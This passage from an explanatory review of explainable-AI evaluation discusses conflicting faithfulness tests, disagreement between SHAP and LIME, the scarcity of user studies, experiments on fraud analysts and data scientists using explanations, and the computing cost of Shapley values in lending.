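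Two tests can correctly give opposite results for the same explanation. For example, a model might refuse anyone with either high debt or missed payments. Suppose an applicant has both, and the explanation names only debt. If the tester removes debt, the model still refuses because of the missed payments, so the score doesn't fall and the explanation fails. If the tester keeps only debt, the model also refuses, so the explanation passes perfectly. The first test checks whether the refusal depended on debt, the second checks whether debt was enough for a refusal, and "the main reason was debt" could mean either.

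Shanklin and colleagues construct a numerical example in which three tests each rank a different explanation first. Their model has four features, which could be income, debt, missed payments and job tenure. The applicant's refusal score is 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The third test measures the average squared error between these four falls and the numbers the explanation gives the features.

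| Top two features in the explanation | Fall when only these two remain (smaller is better) | Fall when these two are removed (larger is better) | Error in predicting single removals (smaller is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | 19 | 14 | **0** |
| Debt, missed payments | **13** | 15 | 25.5 |
| Missed payments, job tenure | 14 | **19** | 28 |

The first explanation matches all four single removals exactly but does worst on the other two tests. The model is fairly ordinary, since removing a feature never raises its score. Its features interact, as they do in most complex models, so the effect of removing two together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

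Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no test is correct in general, and that people should choose one based on what they will use the explanation to claim. They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and reports the largest shares.

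In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would mention late payments and enquiries instead. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

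Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this letter, but it fails for the model that refuses people for either debt or missed payments. For an applicant who has both, changing only one wouldn't change the decision, so neither would count as a reason. The bank has to decide, on grounds other than mathematics, whether the letter should divide up responsibility for the score or help the applicant find errors.

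These conflicts also occur outside constructed examples. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compares many measures and finds that their rankings of explanation methods differ especially on faithfulness. Tests that work in similar ways tend to produce similar rankings, so results from three closely related tests may look like independent confirmations when they are not. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of explanations written by language models gave opposite results in 48% of cases on one set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

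One response is to evaluate the tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes measuring how often a test gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. To get pairs where the more faithful explanation is already known, the study compares explanations from real methods with random ones. A test that fails this comparison is useless, but passing it doesn't show that the test can correctly rank explanations from LIME and SHAP.

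### Agreement with a domain expert

The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied judged explanations by whether they matched the views of experts in the field. This suits companies, which usually employ such experts and can get their answer in minutes without writing code.

A credit expert knows about borrowers but not about what the model computes. If the model relies on a clerical code because the code happens to track missed payments, a faithful explanation should look wrong to the expert.

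| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses sensible reasons** | Looks right | May look wrong, so the lender distrusts a good model |
| **Model relies on the clerical code** | Looks wrong and reveals the fault | May look right, so the fault stays hidden |

The expert sees only whether the explanation looks right or wrong, and each result can come about in two ways. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects warnings from many researchers that an unreasonable explanation may come from an error in the model or in the explanation method, and that the expert can't tell which by looking at the explanation. The case in the bottom right cell of the table is the most dangerous, because people don't investigate an explanation they find convincing.

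Researchers found that some heat maps for image classifiers look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any information about the classifier. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the classifier recognised the bird's shape, when the map would have shown the outline regardless of what the classifier recognised.

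The same researchers proposed catching this by scrambling the model's learned numbers and generating the explanation again to see whether it changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation can pass this check and still be wrong. But the check needs no expert, and a company with access to its own model could run it before consulting one.

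Academics often rely on expert agreement too. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their word for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe). Coherence was one of the two properties researchers measured most often, ahead of correctness. Of the papers that introduced a method and measured its quality, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. For example, a researcher may calculate how far a heat map overlaps with the region a person marked as important. The result is a number, but it still measures agreement with a person's judgment, so it has the same flaw as asking the credit expert.

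Some researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect, and so penalise methods that describe the model more accurately. That is a good argument against using people to judge faithfulness, but user studies are still needed to find out whether loan officers can use an explanation, which no automatic test can show.

### When two explanations conflict

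Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision. Suppose one method ranks the reasons for a refusal as income, debt and age, and another ranks them as income, job tenure and debt. Krishna and colleagues define several measures of how far such lists agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear in both lists:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

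Here k is 3, and both lists contain income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position. Income comes first in both lists, but debt is second in one and third in the other, so rank agreement is 1/3. The conflict makes no difference if the lender gives applicants only the main reason, but if it gives two, the second is either debt or job tenure, depending on which method the lender used.

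Krishna and colleagues based these measures on half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found disagreements between the results. Most looked at the top five to ten features. They counted it as a disagreement if the top features differed (21 people), if their order differed (18) or if a feature counted for the outcome under one method and against it under another (19). All but one said the numbers from different methods were not comparable. All 25 already used these methods in their daily work, so the figures don't show how common the problem is among data scientists in general.

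One interviewee had seen two explanations of a loan refusal. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This is the same test the expert applied. The first explanation makes more sense, but that doesn't show that it describes the model.

Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement directly, with six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on a set of German credit records with 20 features than on COMPAS records with seven, possibly because more features give them more ways to differ. They disagreed even more on a model that sorted news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to under 10% of the top words. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features when both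 worked with the same large regions of the image. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the data and on how the methods divide them up.

To find out how people resolve conflicts, the team ran a separate online study with 25 other participants, about half of them academics. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data and said which explanation they would rely on. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

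- One method was better because of its theory or because it was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data (23%).

Only the second reason involves looking at the explanation itself, and it concerns whether the explanation is plausible. The other two amount to trusting a method's reputation. When SHAP was one of the two methods shown, participants who saw a disagreement chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time.

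The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses showed people using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing what to do. It comes from 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way of deciding. The other two used a measure of faithfulness, so the 86% is 12 people. The study is good evidence that even people who know these methods have no agreed procedure for handling conflicts. But Krishna and colleagues don't say how many of the 12 worked in companies, so the study can't show that industry handles conflicts worse than academia.

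Two explanations can conflict without either being wrong. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* attributes the differences to the lack of an agreed definition of "important". Feature attribution methods are all meant to show which features are important, but each measures importance in a slightly different sense. Habitually using a favourite method is therefore reasonable for someone who knows what it measures.

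*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), partly written by staff at the company Arthur, takes the more practical approach of training models with agreement between explanation methods as an additional goal, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. A company would then have to account for conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training may still help if it makes the model behave more simply around each applicant, because the methods would then be more likely to give similar explanations. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the methods they compared disagreed about as much on neural networks as on simple logistic regression, or more.

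### How often researchers test explanations on people

Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% measured quality in some way and 22% included a user study. Experts in a real application took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Reliance on anecdotes alone declined over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

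Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a far lower figure of 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They collected the papers with a professional librarian from Scopus, a large database of research publications. They then searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers. Three people assessed each of these and found that 128 had a human study, 109 had none, and 16 were off topic.

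| Who counted | Papers | How they found studies with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from twelve conferences | Read the papers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | Had a language model read what the papers claim | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from all fields | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |

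The gap between 11% and 0.7% comes largely from how the teams counted. Suh and colleagues' search phrases don't include "user study", the most common name for such work, so their 253 papers leave out any whose abstract uses only that term. They also leave out papers that describe a study only in the main text. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers, so 128 is a minimum. The language model that Moshkovitz and colleagues used could find a study anywhere in a paper, though it could also count claims that don't qualify.

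The pools of papers also differ. Scopus covers every field, including papers in which a chemist uses SHAP to study a material and has no end users to test. Suh and colleagues acknowledge such cases but think they are a small minority. They also argue that even if their search missed nine out of ten studies, the true share would be only 7%. This is a fair defence of their main point, though 7% is much closer to 11% than to 0.7%.

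The drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer either, because the two counts cover different papers. Nauta and colleagues included language, vision and web search conferences, which the 11% count leaves out, and counted only papers that introduce a method. A cautious reading of all three counts is that most papers never test explanations on people, though the exact share depends on which papers are included.

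Many of the existing studies are weak. Among the 128, Suh and colleagues found 13 that didn't report how many people took part, and several with only two or three experts. Many used students in place of pilots or doctors. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. A bank looking for evidence that a method helps loan officers would find little it could use, even among these papers.

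### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark would let researchers and companies compare methods by the same standard. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, in 41 families. They argue that many of these measures are unreliable because there is no known correct explanation to compare with, and they build artificial data for which the correct explanation is known.

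Their benchmark covers black-and-white images, tables and time series. Each input consists of separate parts, and the data are designed so that removing a part leaves an input that still looks normal. This avoids the strange applications that ordinary removal tests create. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when that part disappears:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

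They tested nine widely used methods against these values and found significant limitations.

The benchmark calculates its correct answer by removing one part at a time, which is one side of the dispute between faithfulness tests. For the model that refuses people for either debt or missed payments, an applicant with both would get a true importance of zero for each, although nothing else caused the refusal. In the Wells Fargo example, the formula gives 4 to each half of the pair, while the Shapley value gives 2. SHAP could therefore score lower for sharing out joint effects, which is what its designers intended. A company should use the results only if it also wants to know what happens when one thing changes.

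Other benchmarks take the correct answer from the data instead of the model. XAI-Bench generates inputs at random and calculates the target from a known formula, so the importance of each input is known in advance. In June 2026, *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) used it to compare a new method with LIME, SHAP and random numbers. The benchmark assumes that the model has learned the formula. If the model has learned something else, an explanation that is faithful to the model will get a low score. Nauta and colleagues therefore advise researchers who use artificial data to first confirm that the model is almost perfectly accurate.

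Researchers still disagree about which kind of answer matters. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, criticise popular methods for giving importance to features unrelated to what the model predicts. This is a serious fault if a doctor wants to learn about a disease from the explanation. But a model may use such a feature, for instance to correct for noise in another one, and an engineer trying to understand the model would want the explanation to include it. Haufe and colleagues propose defining the problem for each use and measuring correctness against that definition, which would produce several benchmarks instead of one.

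A company can test an explanation method before researchers agree on a benchmark. One check that Nauta and colleagues list is to apply the method to a model that people can read. The lender could train a short decision tree on its own loan data, run SHAP on it, and see whether the tree uses the features that SHAP ranks highest. If SHAP gives a high rank to a column that the tree never uses, the lender knows that the method or its settings are unsuitable, whatever the credit expert thinks of the result. Passing the check would be weaker evidence, because a method that works on a short tree may still fail on a neural network.

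## Do explanations improve decisions at work?

Practitioners and academics both expect explanations to build trust and help people decide, and most people who have used them say they helped. Researchers have measured actual decisions much less often, and the results are less favourable. In the most realistic experiment, professional fraud analysts decided no better with explanations than with the model's score alone, although they felt more confident. In factory inspection, however, heat maps seem to have helped.

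### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose the lender adds explanations to its loan officers' screens and wants to know whether they work. "Work" could mean any of four things.

| Outcome | What the lender would measure |
|---|---|
| Liking | Whether officers say they want to keep the explanations |
| Feeling of understanding | Whether officers say they understand why the model refuses people |
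| Appropriate reliance | How often officers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong |
| Better decisions | How many applications officers judge correctly, what mistakes cost, and how long decisions take |

A questionnaire is enough to measure liking and the feeling of understanding. Reliance is harder to measure because it requires cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, participants predict whether 15 students will drop out, with help from an AI that is right about 11 of them. Simple models were over 95% accurate on this task, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions in one round and weakened a real model in another.

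"Trust" usually means a questionnaire answer or the share of recommendations that people follow, and both can rise while decisions get worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 loan applications, the model judges 80 correctly.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 78 |
| Officer overrules the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 2 |
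| Officer follows the model, right or wrong | 80 | 96 |
| Officer decides correctly | 84 | 80 |

The explanations make nearly every recommendation look reasonable, so the officer follows 96 of them instead of 80. This corrects six decisions but makes ten others wrong. The officer now does no better than the model would alone.

Some recent experiments test this directly. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians' decisions with a simulation in which they always followed the AI. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counts the people who were more accurate than the AI that advised them. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than it. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, but lower among those who read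 a persuasive one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that persuasive explanations stop people from correcting the AI.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. An online retailer's model approves transactions with low risk scores and rejects those with high ones, and analysts review the cases in between.

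The analysts first judged 200 transactions from the raw data, then 200 with the model's score as well. After that they judged 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a feature-attribution method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if away from it.

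The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than chance. With explanations, accuracy was between 57% and 60%, but none of the explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone.

The set-up was also unrealistic because half of the transactions were fraudulent. The analysts normally see far less fraud, so they may have been too willing to approve transactions. They caught only 25% to 36% of the fraudulent ones.

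In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but new transactions. The new experiment used the actual fraud rate of 15% and 500 transactions per condition. Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The researchers also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

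They judged decisions mainly by money, because the retailer loses more from some mistakes than from others. Their measure is

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

A missed fraud counts as a loss of three times the transaction's value. Refusing an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving an honest customer brings in four times the value, one for the sale and three for future business. Suppose an analyst reviews ten transactions of $100, two of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 8 × $400 = $3,200. If the analyst refuses one honest customer and misses one fraud, the loss is $80 + $300 = $380, and the regret is $380 / $3,200, or 11.9%.

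Accuracy would be a poor measure here. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. But if all transactions had the same value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than the real analysts' regret in any condition.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, repeat | Regret, repeat | Seconds per decision, repeat | "Sure" of decision, repeat |
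|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 | 24% |
| Also SHAP | 60% | 82% | 9.7% | 67 | 27% |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 10.0% | 66 | 33% |
| Also LIME | 59% | 83% | 11.6% | 58 | 36% |
| Also random features | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 | About the same as score alone |
| Also irrelevant features | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 | About the same as score alone |

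In the repeat, the score made analysts significantly more accurate and much faster, though the small fall in regret could be due to chance. The times include an assumed ten minutes for each transaction an analyst passed to a senior colleague. With the score, analysts did this for 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Adding explanations did not significantly change accuracy or regret. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and analysts did about as well with the random features as with the real explanations. Analysts who saw LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst regret, because they approved more honest customers and caught 39% of the fraud instead of 49%. A company that looked only at accuracy would have picked LIME, though the difference in regret may be due to chance.

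The analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They could tell good explanations from sham ones, since they rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, but this didn't help them recognise fraud.

The analysts' opinions were not a stable guide either. In the original experiment, they rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They liked LIME least, perhaps because the same feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. In the repeat, however, LIME made them most confident.

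Making the experiment more realistic reversed the effect of the score, which harmed accuracy in the original and improved it in the repeat. The result for explanations changed much less, and neither experiment shows that they improve accuracy over the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but the original paper reports no significant gain over the score alone.

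Three analysts is a very small sample, even if they were all the specialists the company had. With 500 transactions per condition, chance can shift the difference in accuracy between two conditions by nearly five percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit. It also used only transactions for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and its explanations may be least informative in those cases.

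The conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may partly explain why analysts got faster with the score. Practice can't explain why they then slowed down, but the novelty of the explanations might. Of the explanations, SHAP came first and took analysts the longest. By the time they saw the sham explanations, which came last, they may have learned to ignore the panel. One analyst said that skipping explanations that made no sense saved time.

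### Data scientists and the charts they misread

Data scientists know how models work, so they should be better placed than fraud analysts to use explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

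The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as careless software might do to fill in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One wrote that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

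On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, but this overstates how much the explanation tools helped. Ten people noticed that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, which they could have seen without a tool. Four of the problems were faults planted in the data, and participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 possible cases, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

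In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names shuffled, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the other respondents did, but they rated it as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents gave the faulty model a favourable rating for deployment. Only 5.6% could say accurately what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and another 16.4% were partly right.

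People who read the charts more accurately, and those with more experience, were less willing to deploy the model. Understanding a faulty model should have that effect. An explanation that people understand may therefore lower their trust, and a company that measures success by higher trust would count that explanation as a failure.

Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tool, so they can't say whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one. Their comparison of the tools is better supported. People who used the readable model interpreted its charts more accurately than SHAP users interpreted theirs, and with less mental effort, which supports Rudin's preference for such models. A different tool also did better in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), where most of the ten practitioners successfully used it to answer questions, despite trouble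 with the underlying statistics. The researchers credit well-designed tutorials, but Kaur's participants had tutorials too, so a tutorial alone is evidently not enough.

### LinkedIn's 8%

Companies rarely publish how explanations affect their business, but LinkedIn has published a test that involved real customers and real money. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a tool that predicts which business customers will spend more when they renew their contracts and which may leave. A method such as SHAP identifies the features behind each prediction, and templates turn them into sentences, such as one about a change in the number of people viewing a customer's job advertisements. LinkedIn added these sentences after sales staff in a focus group said they needed to know the reasons behind a score before they could act on it.

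In the test, each salesperson saw scores and explanations for a random half of their customers and neither for the rest. Each group had about 4,500 customers in total. After six months, renewal bookings, measured against their targets, were 8.08% higher for the customers with scores and explanations.

The Cyprus Mail (2022) reported an 8% gain under the headline *AI is explaining itself to humans and its paying off*. The test doesn't support that headline. It compared customers who had both scores and explanations with customers who had neither, so the whole gain could have come from the scores, as most of the benefit did for the fraud analysts. A third group with scores but no explanations would have shown whether the explanations contributed to the gain.

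Even the gain from the whole tool may be smaller than it looks. Salespeople had customers in both halves and limited time. If they moved time from customers without a score to customers with one, the gap would widen even if total sales stayed the same. The result also covers only staff who opened the tool at least once. Jena and colleagues, who all worked at LinkedIn, give no margin of error.

The researchers report a larger gain of 20.4% among 280 salespeople who became regular users, compared with 596 who remained occasional users. The groups weren't randomly assigned. The researchers matched salespeople on factors such as region, experience and customer size, but couldn't match them on ambition, which may lead people both to use a new tool and to sell more.

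Explanations may still have helped at LinkedIn by persuading sales staff to use the scores. If staff ignore a score shown on its own, a sentence that gets them to look at it is worth money, even if it doesn't improve their judgement about any particular customer. The fraud experiments could not detect this benefit because the analysts had to review every transaction.

### Explanations written by a language model

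SHAP charts confuse many people, and a language model can now describe them in plain words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether these descriptions help. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts, on subjects such as credit risk and faulty circuit boards, with and without descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants saw the charts with descriptions first, and the other half saw the charts without them first.

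On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were largest among people who rarely used explanation tools. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar.

These results measure how participants felt. They made no decisions, and nobody tested whether they had understood the charts. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that merely sounded logical could have had the same effect. They also found that people whose sense of understanding rose most tended to gain the most trust. Kaur's data scientists took a test of how well they read the charts, and those who read them better were less willing to use the model. At least when the model is faulty, feeling that one understands may increase trust, while actually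 understanding may reduce it.

Another problem is that the language model was told to say how the explanation helps real users and to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original research. The text about circuit boards therefore ended with a statement that such heat maps had made inspectors much more accurate. Participants might trust a prediction more after reading that, even if the rest of the text didn't make the chart clearer. A fairer comparison would have given both groups the favourable figures, or neither.

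### Inspectors and clinicians

The figures in that text, from an experiment by Senoner and colleagues on finding defects in manufactured products, are among the best evidence that explanations can improve decisions. According to the text, heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and faulty boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Inspectors found 93% of the defects instead of 82% and worked just as fast. Truss and colleagues add that heat maps improved performance on medical images.

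One plausible reason that explanations help inspectors but not fraud analysts is that an inspector can check a heat map at once. The map marks a place on the board, and the inspector looks there and sees whether a part is missing. A fraud analyst who learns that a billing address raised the score still has to work out whether the customer is a thief. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data. If this is right, explanations should help most when checking them takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Nobody has tested this by comparing the two jobs directly.

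The choice of comparison also matters a great deal in medicine. Truss and colleagues cite a radiology experiment in which a language model's explanations improved diagnoses. They say in one place that the comparison was with no help from a language model, and in another that it was with the model's standard output. Only a comparison with the standard output would show that the explanations themselves helped. They also cite a meta-analysis that pooled many experiments and found that explanations improve performance on average. This average is little evidence of the value of explanations unless the control groups also saw the AI's predictions.

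Hospitals could also limit the damage from wrong predictions without explaining anything. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), one group of clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, and another saw only the accurate ones. For each wrong prediction, the second group instead saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Hiding the wrong predictions reduced the overall harm from relying on the AI, but clinicians missed more conditions. The researchers knew which predictions were wrong, but a hospital would have to rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

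### Uses that these experiments do not measure

Explanations may be worth having even if they don't improve the immediate decision. In *Explainable AI*, Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues list other purposes, including evaluating a system, justifying its use and controlling its output.

Engineers at the chip-maker Infineon held a similar view. Mević and Krivić (2026), in *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, interviewed four of them for about 15 minutes each. The engineers wanted explanations mainly to find out what had gone wrong and where to look for the error. To decide whether to trust a system, they would run it alongside existing procedures, compare the results and see whether it reduced scrap. Using explanations to find errors and trials to decide on trust is sensible, though four engineers are too few to represent the industry.

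The case for explanations is strongest for debugging. If an explanation leads an engineer to one bad column in the lender's data, fixing it improves every later decision, a benefit that an experiment on individual loan decisions would never show. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who understood a system better were also better at debugging it. But debugging can be measured too, and the data scientists in Kaur's study missed most of the planted faults. A company could plant a few faults and count how many its engineers find in an hour with and without the explanation tool.

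Explanations could also help people contest decisions. An applicant who learns that the lender refused the loan because of a debt repaid years ago can ask for a correction, which matters to the applicant even if the officers' average accuracy stays the same. The right measure would be how many errors applicants find and how many appeals succeed, but none of these experiments measured either.

Accountability is harder to judge. If the lender stores an explanation with every refusal, an auditor can later look for patterns that no officer would notice in a single case. The explanations must be faithful to the model for this to work, even if they don't help the officer. It is risky to also count the officer's approval as a safeguard, because explanations made the fraud analysts more confident but no more accurate.

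## What keeps explanation methods out of products?

Practitioners report trouble producing explanations fast enough for a product, keeping the software working, and turning the output into something the recipient can use. Researchers have done a lot to reduce the computation required. They have done much less about software maintenance, staff training and fit with the product, where work seldom leads to a publishable new method.

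### The obstacles practitioners name

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Most worked for firms that supply AI systems to other businesses. Eight had no standard practice for explaining their models, though two of those eight used SHAP. Of the others, one built custom dashboards for different audiences, and another used an opaque model to make decisions, then added statistics to make them easier to follow.

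Habiba and colleagues sort the difficulties into eight categories. Dhaini and colleagues list ten barriers and seven remedies, but give no counts for them. The two lists don't match exactly, so the pairing in this table is approximate.

| Difficulty | People who raised it, of 14 (Habiba and colleagues) | Related barriers (Dhaini and colleagues) | Proposed remedies (Dhaini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
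| Communicating with non-specialists | 10 | People understand the same explanation differently | Explanations tailored to each kind of user |
| No standard approach | 7 | No agreed terms, standards or guidelines | – |
| Understanding an opaque model | 6 | Common methods fail on very large models | More efficient methods |
| Balancing explainability with other qualities | 5 | Explainable models perform worse | – |
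| Winning trust | 5 | – | – |
| Limited resources | 3 | High computing and memory needs; explanations too slow for live use | More efficient methods |
| Poor or changing data | 3 | Little data in languages other than English; engineers who don't know the field | – |
| Safety and compliance | 2 | Unclear regulations | Precise legal requirements |
| Judging explanations | – | No agreed way to evaluate them | Benchmarks; datasets that include human explanations |
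| Software | – | Poorly maintained libraries | Maintained libraries that cover more tasks; a shared open-source platform |

The counts depend heavily on how the question was asked. When asked about challenges, five people mentioned balancing explainability with other qualities. When asked directly about trade-offs, nine named security or privacy, seven named accuracy, and six named computing performance or resources. A low count in the table is therefore poor evidence that a difficulty is rare.

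Just before each interview, Habiba and colleagues also showed the interviewee slides about requirements engineering, the work of specifying what software must do. The slides may have steered interviewees towards the study's conclusion that industry needs better ways to specify explanations. They are less likely to have prompted the complaints about computing demands and accuracy, which Dhaini and colleagues also heard.

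### Computing time

An exact Shapley calculation has to consider every combination of features. With 20 features, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. If the lender's model takes 20 milliseconds to score one application, scoring every combination takes about 5.8 hours for a single applicant. Software often fills in the features left out of a combination with values from a set of past applicants and averages the results. With 100 past applicants, the calculation takes about 24 days.

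Sampling makes this manageable. An explanation based on 1,000 altered inputs, at 20 milliseconds each, takes 20 seconds if the computer runs them one at a time. That is fast enough for a loan officer but too slow for a card payment in a shop. Running many inputs at once shortens the wait without reducing the total work. For 10,000 applications a day, the decisions take 200 seconds of computing and the explanations take almost 56 hours. The lender could avoid most of that computing by explaining only refusals, and could run it overnight if nobody needs the explanations immediately.

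Estimating each feature's contribution by sampling introduces random error. Suppose the true contribution to a refusal is 0.12 for debt and 0.10 for missed payments, and each estimate is typically off by 0.02. If the errors are independent, the two features will appear in the wrong order about one time in four. If a letter gives only the main reason, that reason could then change from debt to missed payments when the same application is explained again.

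Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, or 80 seconds instead of 20, and the order would still be wrong in about one run in 13. An engineer can make the software draw the same random samples every time so that the letter never changes, but the error would be just as large.

Researchers and programmers have found ways to avoid much of the computation. SHAP has a faster method for models made of decision trees, which uses the structure of the trees instead of trying every combination of features. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), another method groups related features, so that computation grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each one. It considers only combinations that respect the groups, so its results can differ from ordinary Shapley values. Later releases also sped up the general-purpose method. Computing time should rarely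 stop a lender with 20 columns of data from using SHAP. It is a much more serious obstacle for live decisions and for very large language models. The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found the usual methods infeasible on such models.

### Unclear settings

Someone has to choose the number of samples, and packages that use the same method have very different defaults. For Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, the SHAP manual gives a default of twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,088 samples for 20 features. RAPIDS, a set of tools for graphics processors, uses the same formula. The default in PnPXAI's *KernelShap* is 25, although that package's other defaults suit images divided into regions, which may leave fewer features to assess. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features, which requires at most 256 combinations, and mixes exact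 calculation with sampling when there are more features.

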